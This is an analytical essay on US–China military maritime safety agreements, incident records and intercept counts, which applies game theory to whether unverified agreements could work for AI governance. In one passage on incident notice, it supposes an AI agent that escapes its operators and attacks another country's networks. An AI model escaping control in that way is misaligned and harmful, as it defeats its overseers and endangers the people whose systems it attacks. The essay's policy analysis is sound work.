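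Even when the delegations met, they sometimes discussed different things. In Honolulu in October 2010, the Americans raised several recent incidents in which they thought Chinese ships and aircraft had put lives at risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese side rejected the possibility of accidents and said that any collision would be America's fault if American operations continued. Only the navy led China's delegation, although the American complaints also involved aircraft, but Chinese air force officers attended later talks in November 2017.

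The same disagreement about purpose probably led to the failure of the December 2020 session, which the two militaries described in incompatible terms. They had agreed to meet from 14 to 16 December, by video because of the pandemic. In U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *PLA a 'No-Show' for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020), the American commander, Admiral Phil Davidson, called China's absence "another example that China does not honor its agreements". The Diplomat's *PLA No-Shows US-China Maritime Safety Talks* (2020) reports that Chinese officials apparently gave no warning and did not dial in.

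The Chinese navy's spokesman, Liu Wensheng, replied the next day, as reported in China Daily's *US claims on naval meetings 'distortion of facts'* (2020). He said that China had sent suggestions for topics and arrangements on 18 November, and that the Americans had then pushed their own agenda, shortened the annual meeting, changed its nature and tried to make China attend before the two sides had agreed on topics. He accused the United States of violating the 1998 agreement.

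Each side could find support in the text. Both must accept every agenda item, so China had a case for refusing to start without an agreed list. But a party that cannot take part is supposed to say so in writing, and Liu did not claim that China had done so. The only sign of a dispute over topics in the American release is its last line, where Davidson asks China to treat the talks as "an operational safety dialogue". That request makes little sense unless the Chinese had wanted something else, so Liu's account of an argument over the agenda is believable, though this doesn't settle which side was being unreasonable.

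The quarrel did no lasting damage. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) announced another video session for the same three days a year later, and this time both sides attended. According to the Chinese defence ministry's summary, reported by the South China Morning Post, China urged the Americans to stop sending ships and aircraft to the South China Sea.

### The suspension of 2022 and the return to Honolulu

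In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The Washington Times (2024) lists the maritime talks among several exchanges that Beijing suspended in protest. The dispute did not arise from anything the two navies had done to each other, and they could not have resolved it through talks under the agreement.

The talks resumed after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on 15 November 2023 to restore direct military contacts. The working group met in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April 2024, with eighteen officials on each side (CNN, 2024). They had to review several years of incidents and how the Rules of Behavior memorandum was working, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). The head of the American delegation, an army colonel, said he was encouraged that China was "honoring its commitments". The command had said the opposite less than four years earlier,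 though both statements referred only to whether China attended the talks.

Since then the two sides have met twice a year. Sim's *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks* describes the November 2024 session in Qingdao as both a working group and a plenary, and Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese site on the South China Sea, dates it to 6–8 November. The talks continued after Donald Trump returned to office. Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says* describes the April 2025 session as the first working-level military meeting of his second term, and the November 2025 session as part of a gradual recovery after months of trade tension.

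The Americans said little about the November 2025 session. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025) is only two sentences long, but it mentions that the US Coast Guard took part. The Chinese navy gave more detail in a statement carried in *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025), which said that the delegations went through typical cases of encounters at sea and in the air.

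After the Hawaii meeting of May 2026, CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the two sides agreed that communication helps front-line troops behave more professionally. In the same statement, China repeated its older objection to "close-in reconnaissance", which the talks have not resolved. According to an earlier American account from Kunsan Air Base, such talks are not designed to resolve disagreements.

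The latest session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that the delegations reviewed a year of the Rules of Behavior memorandum, discussed further safety measures and agreed on the agenda for the 2027 working groups. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) says only that they exchanged ideas on topics for 2027. A settled agenda would matter, given what happened in 2020.

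### Why the agreement outlived each suspension

China could have ended the MMCA at any time by giving notice, but it stopped attending meetings instead. The agreement stayed in force, so nobody had to renegotiate or ratify anything in 2024. Once the two presidents had agreed to resume contacts, officials only had to arrange a date, a place and an agenda, and a colonel could lead the delegation.

An obvious objection to these talks is that they stop when relations are bad, which is when they are needed. The 2022 suspension is the best example. In autumn 2023, the Pentagon accused Chinese pilots of large numbers of risky approaches to American and allied aircraft, but the forum for discussing such charges was still suspended and had not met for almost two years. American officials have long complained about such suspensions. In January 2011, Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said that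 military contacts should not serve as a reward or a punishment.

Cancelling meetings may help the agreement survive. When Washington sells arms to Taiwan or a senior politician visits, Beijing wants to show anger, and cancelling a meeting is one of the least damaging ways to do it. A cancellation is public and easy to reverse, and it leaves the agreement in place. If China could protest only by withdrawing, it might eventually withdraw, and a later government would then have to negotiate a new text when relations were worse.

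I put less weight on this reply because suspending the talks has been a way of applying pressure as well as a signal. The Congressional Research Service records an argument that American officials gave China leverage by valuing the contacts so highly, because Beijing could then hope to get more in return for agreeing to meet. In January 2021 the Service thought China was using the talks this way less often than before, but the longest confirmed break began nineteen months later.

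How much a suspension matters also depends on what is suspended. A yearly review of incidents can still be useful when it is late, since delegations can go back over several years of events, as they could in Honolulu in 2024. An emergency line, whether the military telephone or the AI incident channel, is of little use if one side won't answer it during an emergency.

### The telephone that the two sides rarely used

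The MMCA does not cover communication during a crisis. When Ambassador Prueher's calls went unanswered in April 2001, no defence telephone link existed, and the two countries took almost seven more years to set one up. American officials raised the idea in 2003 and formally proposed it in February 2004, but China gave no encouraging sign until June 2007.

The two sides had a direct line but did not always use it. Gates did not use it during the *Impeccable* confrontation of March 2009, and two more years passed before General Chen Bingde, the chief of China's general staff, promised in May 2011 that his side would. His American counterpart, Admiral Mike Mullen, reported the promise that July on a trip to Beijing, where he also said he still wished he could "pick up the phone" in a crisis.

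When nobody calls, the failure is harder to blame on one side than when a call goes unanswered, though an official who doubts that anyone will pick up has less reason to call.

The Obama administration tried to make calls routine. In March, April and May 2013 senior American defence officials spoke by telephone to their Chinese counterparts with no crisis to discuss, and in 2014 the two sides agreed to upgrade the link to video. The 2015 crisis annex had the same aim. Routine calls show that the equipment works and that someone has authority to answer, but an officer who has no instructions yet may still not answer on the day of a collision. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service still reported that observers saw China as reluctant to use the link or commit to crisis procedures.

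### The crisis-communication memorandum

In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to try again. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reports that they would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", citing a release issued at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The release did not describe the memorandum's contents. Presumably both sides thought the telephone link and its 2015 annex were not enough.

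Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth session of their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. In Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), a Chinese defence spokesman said they had discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed and how to avoid miscalculation, but he did not announce a text.

Disagreements inside the American administration may be one reason the talks slowed. Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, reported on 15 November that these disagreements were slowing the negotiations, which the two sides were trying to finish before the Shenzhen summit. If the report is right, the American side was causing delay, whereas with the telephone link the Americans had waited for China.

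The summit passed without any reported signing. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), published on 20 November, describes the Shanghai session, the November working group and the summit but does not mention a signed memorandum. It quotes Xi in Shenzhen calling for crisis-communication mechanisms to be established. The memorandum therefore appears to have been unsigned on that date, eight weeks after the promise to sign it quickly. In the same week, the two sides held their second meeting of the year under the 28-year-old agreement, which needed no new signature.

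## Whether ships and aircraft behaved more safely

The delegations that met in Shanghai could review a full year of encounters between their forces, but outsiders have to rely on those that one of the governments, usually the American one, has publicised. The six best-known encounters are below. The distances come from American accounts.

| Encounter | Closest approach | Outcome | Agreements in force | Use |
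|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EP-3**, off Hainan, 1 April 2001 | Collision | Chinese pilot died; EP-3 landed on Hainan | MMCA | Special meeting five months later |
| ***Impeccable***, south of Hainan, March 2009 | 25 feet | US ship made an emergency stop | MMCA | Telephone link unused; special meeting in August |
| ***Cowpens***, South China Sea, December 2013 | Under 500 yards | US ship took evasive action | MMCA | Crews talked by radio; MMCA meeting the next September |
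| **P-8**, east of Hainan, 19 August 2014 | 20 feet | No collision | MMCA, CUES | MMCA meeting six weeks later |
| ***Decatur***, near Gaven Reef, 30 September 2018 | 45 yards | US ship turned away | All four | Radio warnings; no confirmed MMCA meeting until May 2020 |
| ***Chung-Hoon***, Taiwan Strait, 3 June 2023 | 150 yards | US ship slowed down | All four | None; China had suspended the MMCA talks |

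Sources disagree on some details of these encounters. The Pentagon said the P-8 and the fighter came within 20 feet of each other, while Shimodaira's chapter for the Japanese institute NIDS, *Measures to Enhance Maritime Safety*, gives 35 feet. *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific* dates the *Cowpens* encounter to November rather than December.

All six dangerous approaches happened while at least one agreement was in force. The fatal 2001 collision followed an increase in close Chinese approaches, which Shimodaira dates to around December 2000. An MMCA working group met that same month, so the two militaries had a chance to discuss the problem four months before the collision.

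According to the US Navy, a Chinese navy ship crossed the bow of the cruiser *Cowpens* and stopped, and the two crews then worked out by radio how to pass each other safely. This happened four months before the Pacific navies adopted CUES, so two crews who want to avoid a collision can sometimes do so without a special code.

The two countries had all four agreements in place by the time of the *Decatur* encounter. The American destroyer was sailing close to a reef in the Spratly Islands to contest China's claims there. A Chinese destroyer told it to leave, made a series of increasingly aggressive manoeuvres and came within 45 yards of the *Decatur*'s bow. The *Chung-Hoon* was on a joint passage with a Canadian warship when another Chinese destroyer cut across its bow. The Rules of Behavior memorandum covered both encounters, but neither government could have raised the second in the MMCA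 talks until April 2024, ten months later.

### Accidents and deliberate pressure

In February 2017 an American P-3C patrol aircraft and a Chinese KJ-200 radar plane came within about 1,000 feet of each other near Scarborough Shoal. *Confidence and Security Building Measures in Southeast Asia's Maritime Domain* (Koh, 2023) lists this among the encounters that followed the air-to-air annex. US officials called it unsafe but thought it inadvertent. Both aircraft were large and slow, and their crews could have moved apart if they had spoken in time. Common signals and procedures can make this kind of encounter safer.

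The agreements could not have done much for the *Decatur*. The Chinese crew had said clearly what it wanted, and the Americans had understood. The ships still nearly collided, because the Chinese captain wanted the *Decatur* to leave and the American captain intended to finish his passage.

Many air intercepts are partly deliberate and partly accidental. On the night of 24 October 2023, a Chinese fighter flew within 10 feet of an American B-52 bomber. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command accused the pilot of poor airmanship and was concerned that he did not know how close he had come to a collision. He had presumably been ordered to intercept the bomber, perhaps to unnerve its crew, but it is much less likely that anyone had ordered him to come within 10 feet without noticing. The air-to-air annex already called for pilots to control their closing speed, and by doing so he could have delivered the same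 message from a safer distance. The rules may therefore be of some use even when an approach is deliberate, provided the government behind it wants to frighten the other side rather than cause a collision.

American commanders believe the orders Chinese crews receive from their superiors explain most of the danger. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the Pacific, said he believed the crews had "been directed to be more aggressive", according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. Like Redden and Saunders, he thinks Beijing hopes to make the Americans leave.

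If he is right, reviewing incidents after the fact will have limited effect. According to the same article, a Soviet admiral admitted at an annual INCSEA review in the 1980s that one of his pilots had broken the agreement, and said the man would be punished. Such an admission is much harder to make when the pilot did what his superiors wanted than when he made a mistake or showed off. The article also describes publicity as an obstacle, although it suggests that orders from above may be the harder problem. After the attention that one close intercept received, a Chinese admiral is unlikely ever to admit to bad flying in a similar case, according to the article.

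### How the navies use CUES

The code has changed some habits. In 2017 Rear Admiral Yan Zhengming, the president of China's Dalian Naval Academy, recalled that Chinese captains used to say nothing when they met an American ship, because their English was poor and they had little experience of such encounters. The South China Morning Post's *China's military deploys English skills during tense maritime encounters* reports that China's first aircraft carrier, the *Liaoning*, now has a "CUES unit" that talks to foreign ships and aircraft. Most of its members are officers born after 1995.

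CUES is probably only partly responsible. The Chinese navy was sailing farther from home and meeting more foreigners, so it would have needed English speakers anyway, and Yan's academy was already teaching its cadets English. The officers on the *Liaoning* also use their English to warn foreign aircraft and ships away. These warnings are still safer than silence, because the other crew at least learns what the Chinese officers object to.

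American officials have also said the code works. David Shear, then an assistant secretary of defense, told a Senate hearing in 2015 that both navies had used CUES to reduce the risk of miscalculation and escalation. Shimodaira cites a strategy document from the same year in which the Pentagon said Chinese naval vessels were following the code. The US government had just helped promote the code, and it made both judgments within about a year and a half of the code's adoption.

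The two navies have practised together as well. Shimodaira lists eleven CUES exercises between various navies from June 2014 to June 2017. Three of them definitely took place between American and Chinese ships:

- In December 2014 the destroyer *Sterett* exercised with a Chinese frigate and a supply ship in the Gulf of Aden, where both navies were on anti-piracy duty.
- In February 2015 the *Fort Worth*, a small American warship, exercised with a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea.
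- In August 2016 the destroyer *Benfold* exercised with another Chinese frigate off Qingdao.

Press reports announced two more exercises for 2017, but he could not confirm that they happened. An exercise shows that crews know the signals, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do when one ship is trying to make the other leave.

CUES also gives the two sides a shared list of acts they can object to. In 2020 the Pentagon accused a Chinese destroyer of pointing a laser at a P-8 near Guam and said this violated the code. CUES only advises against this, but the Americans could cite a text that China's navy had accepted, so their complaint was harder to dismiss as based on a purely American standard.

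Nobody knows how many accidents the code has prevented. When two ships exchange their intentions over the radio and pass a mile apart, neither government puts out a statement, and even the officers on the bridge can't say whether they would have collided without the code. The public record consists mainly of encounters that went badly, so it makes the agreements look less useful than they are, though nobody can say by how much.

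### The Pentagon's count of risky intercepts

The most-cited American figure comes from Ely Ratner, then the assistant secretary of defense for the region. On 17 October 2023, when the Pentagon released photographs and videos of Chinese intercepts, he said there had been more than 180 such intercepts since autumn 2021, in remarks published by the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit. That was more than in the previous decade, so the yearly rate had risen at least fivefold.

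The total includes reckless manoeuvres, approaches that were too close or too fast, and cases in which Chinese aircraft released flares or chaff, the metallic strips that confuse radar. In one case the aircraft were 10 feet apart, according to FlightGlobal. The Pentagon's annual report on China, quoted in Fox News' *White House steps up effort to repair China relations*, adds around 100 cases against the aircraft of American allies and partners over the same period, bringing the total to nearly 300.

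Outsiders can't check most of this. The Pentagon's release described 15 incidents in detail, according to ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion*, a tracker run by an Australian think tank, and those make up about one in twelve of the total. The Pentagon called the intercepts "coercive" and "high-risk" instead of its usual "unsafe and unprofessional". According to Air Force Times' *Chinese jets ramp up incidents with US aircraft, new videos show* (2023), Ratner declined to list the criteria separating the two labels. Admiral John Aquilino, then the commander in the Pacific, gave the example of a fighter that flies 15 feet off an American wing for 45 minutes.

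China disputes some of the public cases. The United States said that a Chinese fighter flew within 20 feet of an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft in December 2022. China's military replied that the American crew had made the dangerous approach. Kraska and Pedrozo had predicted this sort of accusation when the two sides signed the air-to-air annex.

Even so, a rise this large is unlikely to come only from a change in labels. It also casts doubt on the apparent calm from late 2018 to at least 2020, when Koh found no major reported air incidents between the two militaries. He suggests that the guidelines for military aircraft that Southeast Asian defence ministers adopted in 2018 might have made both governments more aware of the need for care. But the two countries already had more elaborate rules of their own. And according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Lives Are at Risk'*, the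 Pentagon's release showed that there had been many more risky intercepts in the previous two years than the public knew about. The lack of reports from 2018 to 2020 might mean that Chinese pilots flew more carefully, or that the Pentagon published less.

The Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* found that China had reduced its risky intercepts of American aircraft since late 2023, compared with the two years before. The Pentagon did not say by how much, and Nghiên cứu Biển Đông criticized the claim for lacking detailed context in its *United State 2024 report on military and security developments involving China*. The United States does not appear to have published a total of these intercepts for 2024, 2025 or 2026. ASPI has said it will add American cases to its tracker if unsafe intercepts resume.

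The timing makes it hard to credit the agreements with the improvement. The air-to-air annex had been in place for six years when the surge began in autumn 2021. The MMCA talks were also still running, and both sides attended the session that December. China suspended them only in August 2022, so the suspension can't have started the surge, though it may have prolonged it. Conduct began to improve in late 2023, although the rules had not changed and the delegations did not meet again until April 2024.

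Ratner offered a different explanation for the decline in the Department of Defense's *ASD Ratner and DASD Chase Discussion on the CMPR at CSIS* (2024). He credited the Pentagon's decision to publicize the intercepts, together with very senior-level diplomacy about their dangers. He had an interest in saying so, since he had presented the videos himself. Publicity did not work at once, since the B-52 intercept came only a week after the videos were released. In mid-November Biden and Xi met and agreed to restore military contacts. The videos, the summit and the decline came so close together that nobody outside the two governments can separate the effect of the videos from that of the summit.

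Chinese pilots could not all have become more skilful in the few months the change took, but they could have received new orders. This supports the American view that much of the danger was deliberate. It also means that the danger could return just as quickly if the orders changed again.

The improvement did not extend to America's partners. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that Chinese forces were still making unsafe manoeuvres near allied forces, which are not party to the bilateral memorandum. According to CNA's *China, Philippines trade accusations over South China Sea aircraft encounter* (2026), the Philippines said in October 2026 that a Chinese fighter had repeatedly flown close to one of its patrol aircraft, while China accused the aircraft of entering its airspace illegally. China's better treatment of the United States is weak evidence that the US–China rules were working, because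 the two countries had the same agreement during the surge.

### China's count of American flights

Chinese officials believe the danger comes from the American flights, not from the way Chinese pilots respond to them. The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety* reports that China's navy objected to the flights again after the May 2026 talks. In the officials' view, the simplest way to prevent another collision would be for the Americans to end the flights.

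The South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, a Beijing think tank that publishes a yearly count of American activity, found about 1,200 sorties by large American reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea in 2025, a moderate increase on 2024, according to Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026). American surveillance and survey ships spent a combined 197 days there. Large drones flew about 30 per cent of the reconnaissance sorties, according to *US presence in South China Sea noted* (2026), or about 360 flights.

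The think tank works from open sources and calls its study "An Incomplete Report". The count would miss any flight that left no public trace, so the real number may be higher. The US government has little reason to dispute the general picture, because it acknowledges flying these missions and regards them as lawful.

The Chinese figure measures how often the two sides could meet, while the Pentagon's measures how often a meeting went badly by American standards. As a rough estimate, if the Americans flew about 1,000 sorties a year during the surge, somewhat fewer than in 2025, the 180 risky intercepts over the two years would amount to about one for every eleven flights. The true share would be lower, because the Pentagon also counted intercepts over the East China Sea. Even at the worst time, most reconnaissance flights probably met no intercept that the Pentagon considered risky.

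The Chinese figures also make it less likely that a drop in American flights explains the decline, at least in 2025, when those flights increased. CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* finds that China's forces also became more active overall that year, although the monthly average of Chinese navy vessels from May to December fell from 224 to 218.

The Americans may have given China fewer occasions to object at sea. The think tank found that they carried out fewer freedom-of-navigation operations in 2025, the kind of passage the *Decatur* was making in 2018. On 20 October 2026 the USS *Charleston* sailed near Xianbin Jiao, a disputed reef in the Spratlys. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper, reported that it was the first American warship to enter such waters in more than a year. China's navy said it had sent forces to "track and monitor" the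 ship, according to Xinhua's *Chinese navy tracks U.S. warship near Nansha Qundao* (2026). The navy called the passage illegal but did not mention a close approach. If there was none, the encounter went much better than the *Decatur*'s, but a single encounter is weak evidence of safer behavior.

Hu Bo, who directs the think tank, says American forces have been making "closer and more dangerous" approaches, as if their front-line units were on autopilot. The Global Times article gives no distances or number of cases, so his claim is harder to assess than the Pentagon's charge, which came with some videos. Michael Chase, then the Pentagon official responsible for China, doubted that the Chinese could find American cases like those he raised with them, but said the MMCA talks were the place to present any they had.

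Hu also said that the biggest security risk in the South China Sea was no longer the United States but Japan and the Philippines. He and the Pentagon disagree completely about who is to blame, but both think the most dangerous encounters now involve America's allies.

### Coast guards and maritime militia

Five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable* in 2009. Zlomek, the US Coast Guard captain, identifies two of them as fishing vessels, two as law-enforcement ships and one as a navy intelligence ship. Only the intelligence ship clearly belonged to the Chinese military, whose defense ministry had signed the MMCA. CUES did not yet exist, but it would have applied only to that ship.

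China has since merged most of its maritime law-enforcement agencies into a single coast guard, which has become the world's largest. When Zlomek was writing, about six years after the 2015 summit, it had around 130 ships of more than 1,000 tons. The two biggest displace over 10,000 tons, more than an American cruiser, and carry a 76 mm gun. Analysts have reported that its ships routinely carry a data link that lets them share information about the area with the Chinese navy. A captain who meets one of these ships faces much the same danger as from a warship but can't assume its crew will follow CUES.

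Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 that their coast guards should work towards rules like those in the Rules of Behavior memorandum, but six years later no such rules existed. The US Coast Guard already follows both CUES and the memorandum when it operates in the region, and Zlomek thinks China's could simply do the same. In 2015, China maintained that the existing instruments did not cover its coast guard, but this position became harder to maintain once the service came under military command.

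Zlomek asks whether China prefers to keep its coast guard unpredictable. There is some evidence that it does not. According to Shimodaira, China agreed in March 2016 talks with Singapore that its coast guard would join a CUES exercise. But an exercise with Singapore would not have restricted what Chinese ships did around a disputed reef. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes the coast guard as willing to use violent and aggressive tactics against the Philippines and Vietnam throughout 2024.

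The maritime militia, which uses fishing boats and their crews to support China's claims at sea, would be harder to bring under the rules. The memorandum covers warships and auxiliaries. An auxiliary has to belong to the armed forces or be under their exclusive control, and it has to be on non-commercial government service at the time. A trawler whose private owner fishes for most of the year and goes out on militia duty for the rest probably does not qualify, even though an official Chinese document that Zlomek cites counts the militia as part of the country's armed forces. The trawler's captain still has to obey the ordinary collision regulations, but if he ignores them, China can say that he is a fisherman and that its military was not involved.

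## Whether unverified agreements outlast verified treaties

The case for using the encounter agreements as a model for AI is that the MMCA has survived for 28 years without verification, while the big US–Russian nuclear treaties have collapsed despite having it. Whether this is relevant to AI depends on why governments keep agreements. One important difference is that a militia trawler that cuts across an American ship's bow does so in plain view, whereas many commitments about weapons or software are easy to break in secret.

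### Three games

Game theory gives three different answers, depending on what each side stands to gain from a breach. All the payoffs below are illustrative.

In the head-on game, two ships approach each other bow to bow, and each captain can turn right or left. If both turn right or both turn left, they pass safely and each scores 1. If one turns right and the other left, they collide and each scores −10. Either rule would work, and the collision regulations require right. Once each captain expects the other to turn right, turning left would only cause a collision, so the rule needs no inspector or penalty. Training and clear signals still help, because a captain can break the rule by mistake.

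In the restraint game, two governments, A and B, agree to hold back a weapon or technology. Each pair of numbers below gives A's payoff for one round, then B's.

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two governments played only once, each would do better by breaking the agreement whatever the other did, and both would end up with a payoff of 1. The prospect of future rounds can prevent this. Suppose that each government keeps the agreement until it discovers a breach and then abandons it for good. Let L be the number of rounds before the other side discovers a breach. Let d be the weight a government puts on the next round, so that d = 0.9 means it values a payoff one round away at 90 per cent of the same payoff today.

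A government that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A government that breaks it gets 5 for L rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth

5(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + d^L/(1 − d).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^L, or more simply when **d^L ≥ 0.5**.

With d = 0.9, d^L is 0.53 after six rounds and 0.48 after seven, so restraint holds only if the other side discovers a breach within six rounds. Keeping the agreement yields a total payoff of 30, while a breach yields about 28.7 if it stays hidden for six rounds and about 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven.

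The deadline is sensitive to the numbers:

| Change to the game | Discovery must come within |
|---|---|
| None (d = 0.9) | 6 rounds |
| Both sides care less about the future (d = 0.8) | 3 rounds |
| A secret breach pays 9 a round instead of 5 | 2 rounds |
| The breaker still gets 2 a round after discovery | 3 rounds |
| The breaker still gets 3 a round after discovery | No deadline is short enough |

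The last row is the most worrying for AI. If a government can turn a short secret lead into a lasting advantage, the other side's threat to abandon the agreement no longer deters it, however quickly the other side discovers the breach. Inspectors would have to catch the preparations before the breach gave that government any advantage.

In the pressure game, one government wants another to stop its patrol flights. Each time its pilots crowd a patrol aircraft, the other government becomes a little less willing to fly, a gain of 1 for the first government. Crowding also carries a one per cent chance of a collision, which would mean a loss of 50, or 0.5 on average. The government therefore gains 0.5 from each close pass, and would get nothing in return for giving that up under a rule about safe distances. Detection is irrelevant, because the pilots want the other crew to notice. If the loss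 from a collision were 150, crowding would lose the government 0.5 on average and it would stop. A summit or bad publicity can change the payoffs in this way, but better signals can't. American commanders believe that Beijing orders much of the pressure at sea. If they are right, the two countries are often playing this game.

### Which game each AI measure resembles

*Agreed signals* are closest to the head-on game. If the two governments agreed on a format for urgent messages about an AI system, or on words for how serious an incident is, neither would gain by departing from the agreed usage.

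*Incident notice* is harder to classify because the incentive to report depends on whether the other side would find out anyway. A government that launches a long-range missile knows the other side's satellites will detect it, so it loses little by announcing the test and avoids a dangerous misunderstanding. An AI agent that escaped from its operators and attacked networks in the other country would be similar. But if a model misbehaved inside a laboratory and did no damage elsewhere, a report might reveal a weakness and a capability, and a failure to report would probably go undetected.

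Embarrassment can keep a government from reporting an accident even when the other side has the wreckage. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed more than 100 km inside Pakistan. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) recounts that India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the launch at a press conference 48 hours later. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but not of cruise missile tests. An AI agreement that defined incidents too narrowly would have the same gap, which would probably first appear in an accident nobody had foreseen.

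In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents endorsed keeping a human in control of nuclear decisions. At present, each government seems to have its own reason to do this, since neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war. However, neither can see whether the other is keeping the promise, and the temptation to break it could grow. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from an American security think tank, describes how militaries might reluctantly hand decisions to machines for fear that a rival has already done so and can act faster. A government that came to believe this about its rival would be playing the restraint game with a very long L.

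*Caps on training* are the restraint game with payoffs that make cooperation harder to sustain. A secret breach could bring a large and perhaps lasting advantage, and the field moves so fast that a lead today may be worth much more than restraint in five years' time. A breach could also take a long time to discover. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues for talks without binding limits. It holds that a model's parameter count does not track what the model can do, and that a compliant research programme looks just like a cheating one. It concludes that AI has no measure equivalent to naval tonnage.

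That is too pessimistic about large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are easier to count than parameters. It is more convincing about research that gets better results from the same number of chips. A cap on computing power would need tightening every time such research succeeded, and inspectors could miss the most important breach even if they counted every chip correctly.

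Neither military wants its own systems to fail, but CNAS warns of a "race to the bottom" in which each side cuts safety testing short for fear that the other will deploy first. A side that keeps a promise to test properly therefore risks deploying second, even though both sides would be better off if both kept the promise.

Some AI measures would restrict actions that one government might use deliberately to pressure the other. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, suggest that Washington and Beijing look for ways to discourage cyberattacks on ports, hospitals and power grids. An agreed rule might stop one government's AI agents from probing the other's grid by accident or through carelessness, but a government probing the grid to frighten the other over Taiwan would have to give up the pressure it wanted to exert.

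### INCSEA's record

The 1972 US–Soviet agreement is the best evidence that rules without inspectors can last, since it has outlasted the Soviet Union. It began with collisions that neither navy seems to have intended. In 1967 American and Soviet warships struck each other in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Griffiths reports that the collisions caused some dents and broken guardrails, but that Gerald Ford, then House Republican leader, wanted future orders to American captains to cover the possible use of weapons. The Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, replied that it was easy to imagine what would happen if warships began shooting whenever they collided.

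The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. The two navies then needed only two rounds of talks, in October 1971 and May 1972.

INCSEA prohibits several kinds of harassment, including simulated attacks and shining searchlights at another ship's bridge. Each side gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, and a table of signals covers common situations. In a US Navy instruction quoted by FAS, UY2 means "I am preparing to conduct missile exercises" and ZL3 means that a ship has received a signal but not understood it. In 1973 the parties extended the rules to non-military ships, which the US–China agreements still do not clearly cover. The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one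 side gives notice to end it.

The Soviets wanted INCSEA to set fixed minimum distances. They accepted general rules of conduct instead, Moss writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, on the promise that the two sides could return to the question. The two sides never settled it, and in 2016 a retired Russian admiral who chaired the parliament's defence committee was still complaining that the agreement didn't specify a distance of approach.

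#### Whether it changed behaviour

The same US Navy instruction, from 2008, says that the agreement "greatly reduced friction" between the navies, but this is one party's opinion, written long afterwards. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a book by the historian David Winkler, reports that he lists some 250 hostile encounters between American forces and those of the Soviet Union or its clients. This total shows how common the encounters were, but not whether the agreement reduced them. Testing that would require comparing yearly rates before and after 1972, adjusted for how many ships each navy had at sea.

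Officials' accounts of what the annual reviews changed are better evidence. In 1983 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, told reporters that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, also records Lehman's admission that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers because the Soviets had objected. Lehman's account deserves some weight because he served in an administration not inclined to flatter Moscow and was describing a concession by his own side.

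The reviews also continued when relations were terrible. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans counted eight Soviet violations against the USS *Harlan County* as it watched an exercise in the Barents Sea. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing that May's review in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser argued that the Soviets might then claim that Washington had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County*. The delegation went but refused the usual lavish hospitality. The Soviet officers were rather hurt and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

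Beijing has treated the MMCA talks differently, cancelling them over disputes that had nothing to do with ships. Alberque and colleagues suggest that INCSEA has lasted because the two navies negotiated it and run it themselves, at some distance from politics. But the American navy was not entirely free to decide, since Hayward needed the Pentagon's approval to postpone the meeting. Neither government saw the meeting as a favour to the other, which may have mattered at least as much.

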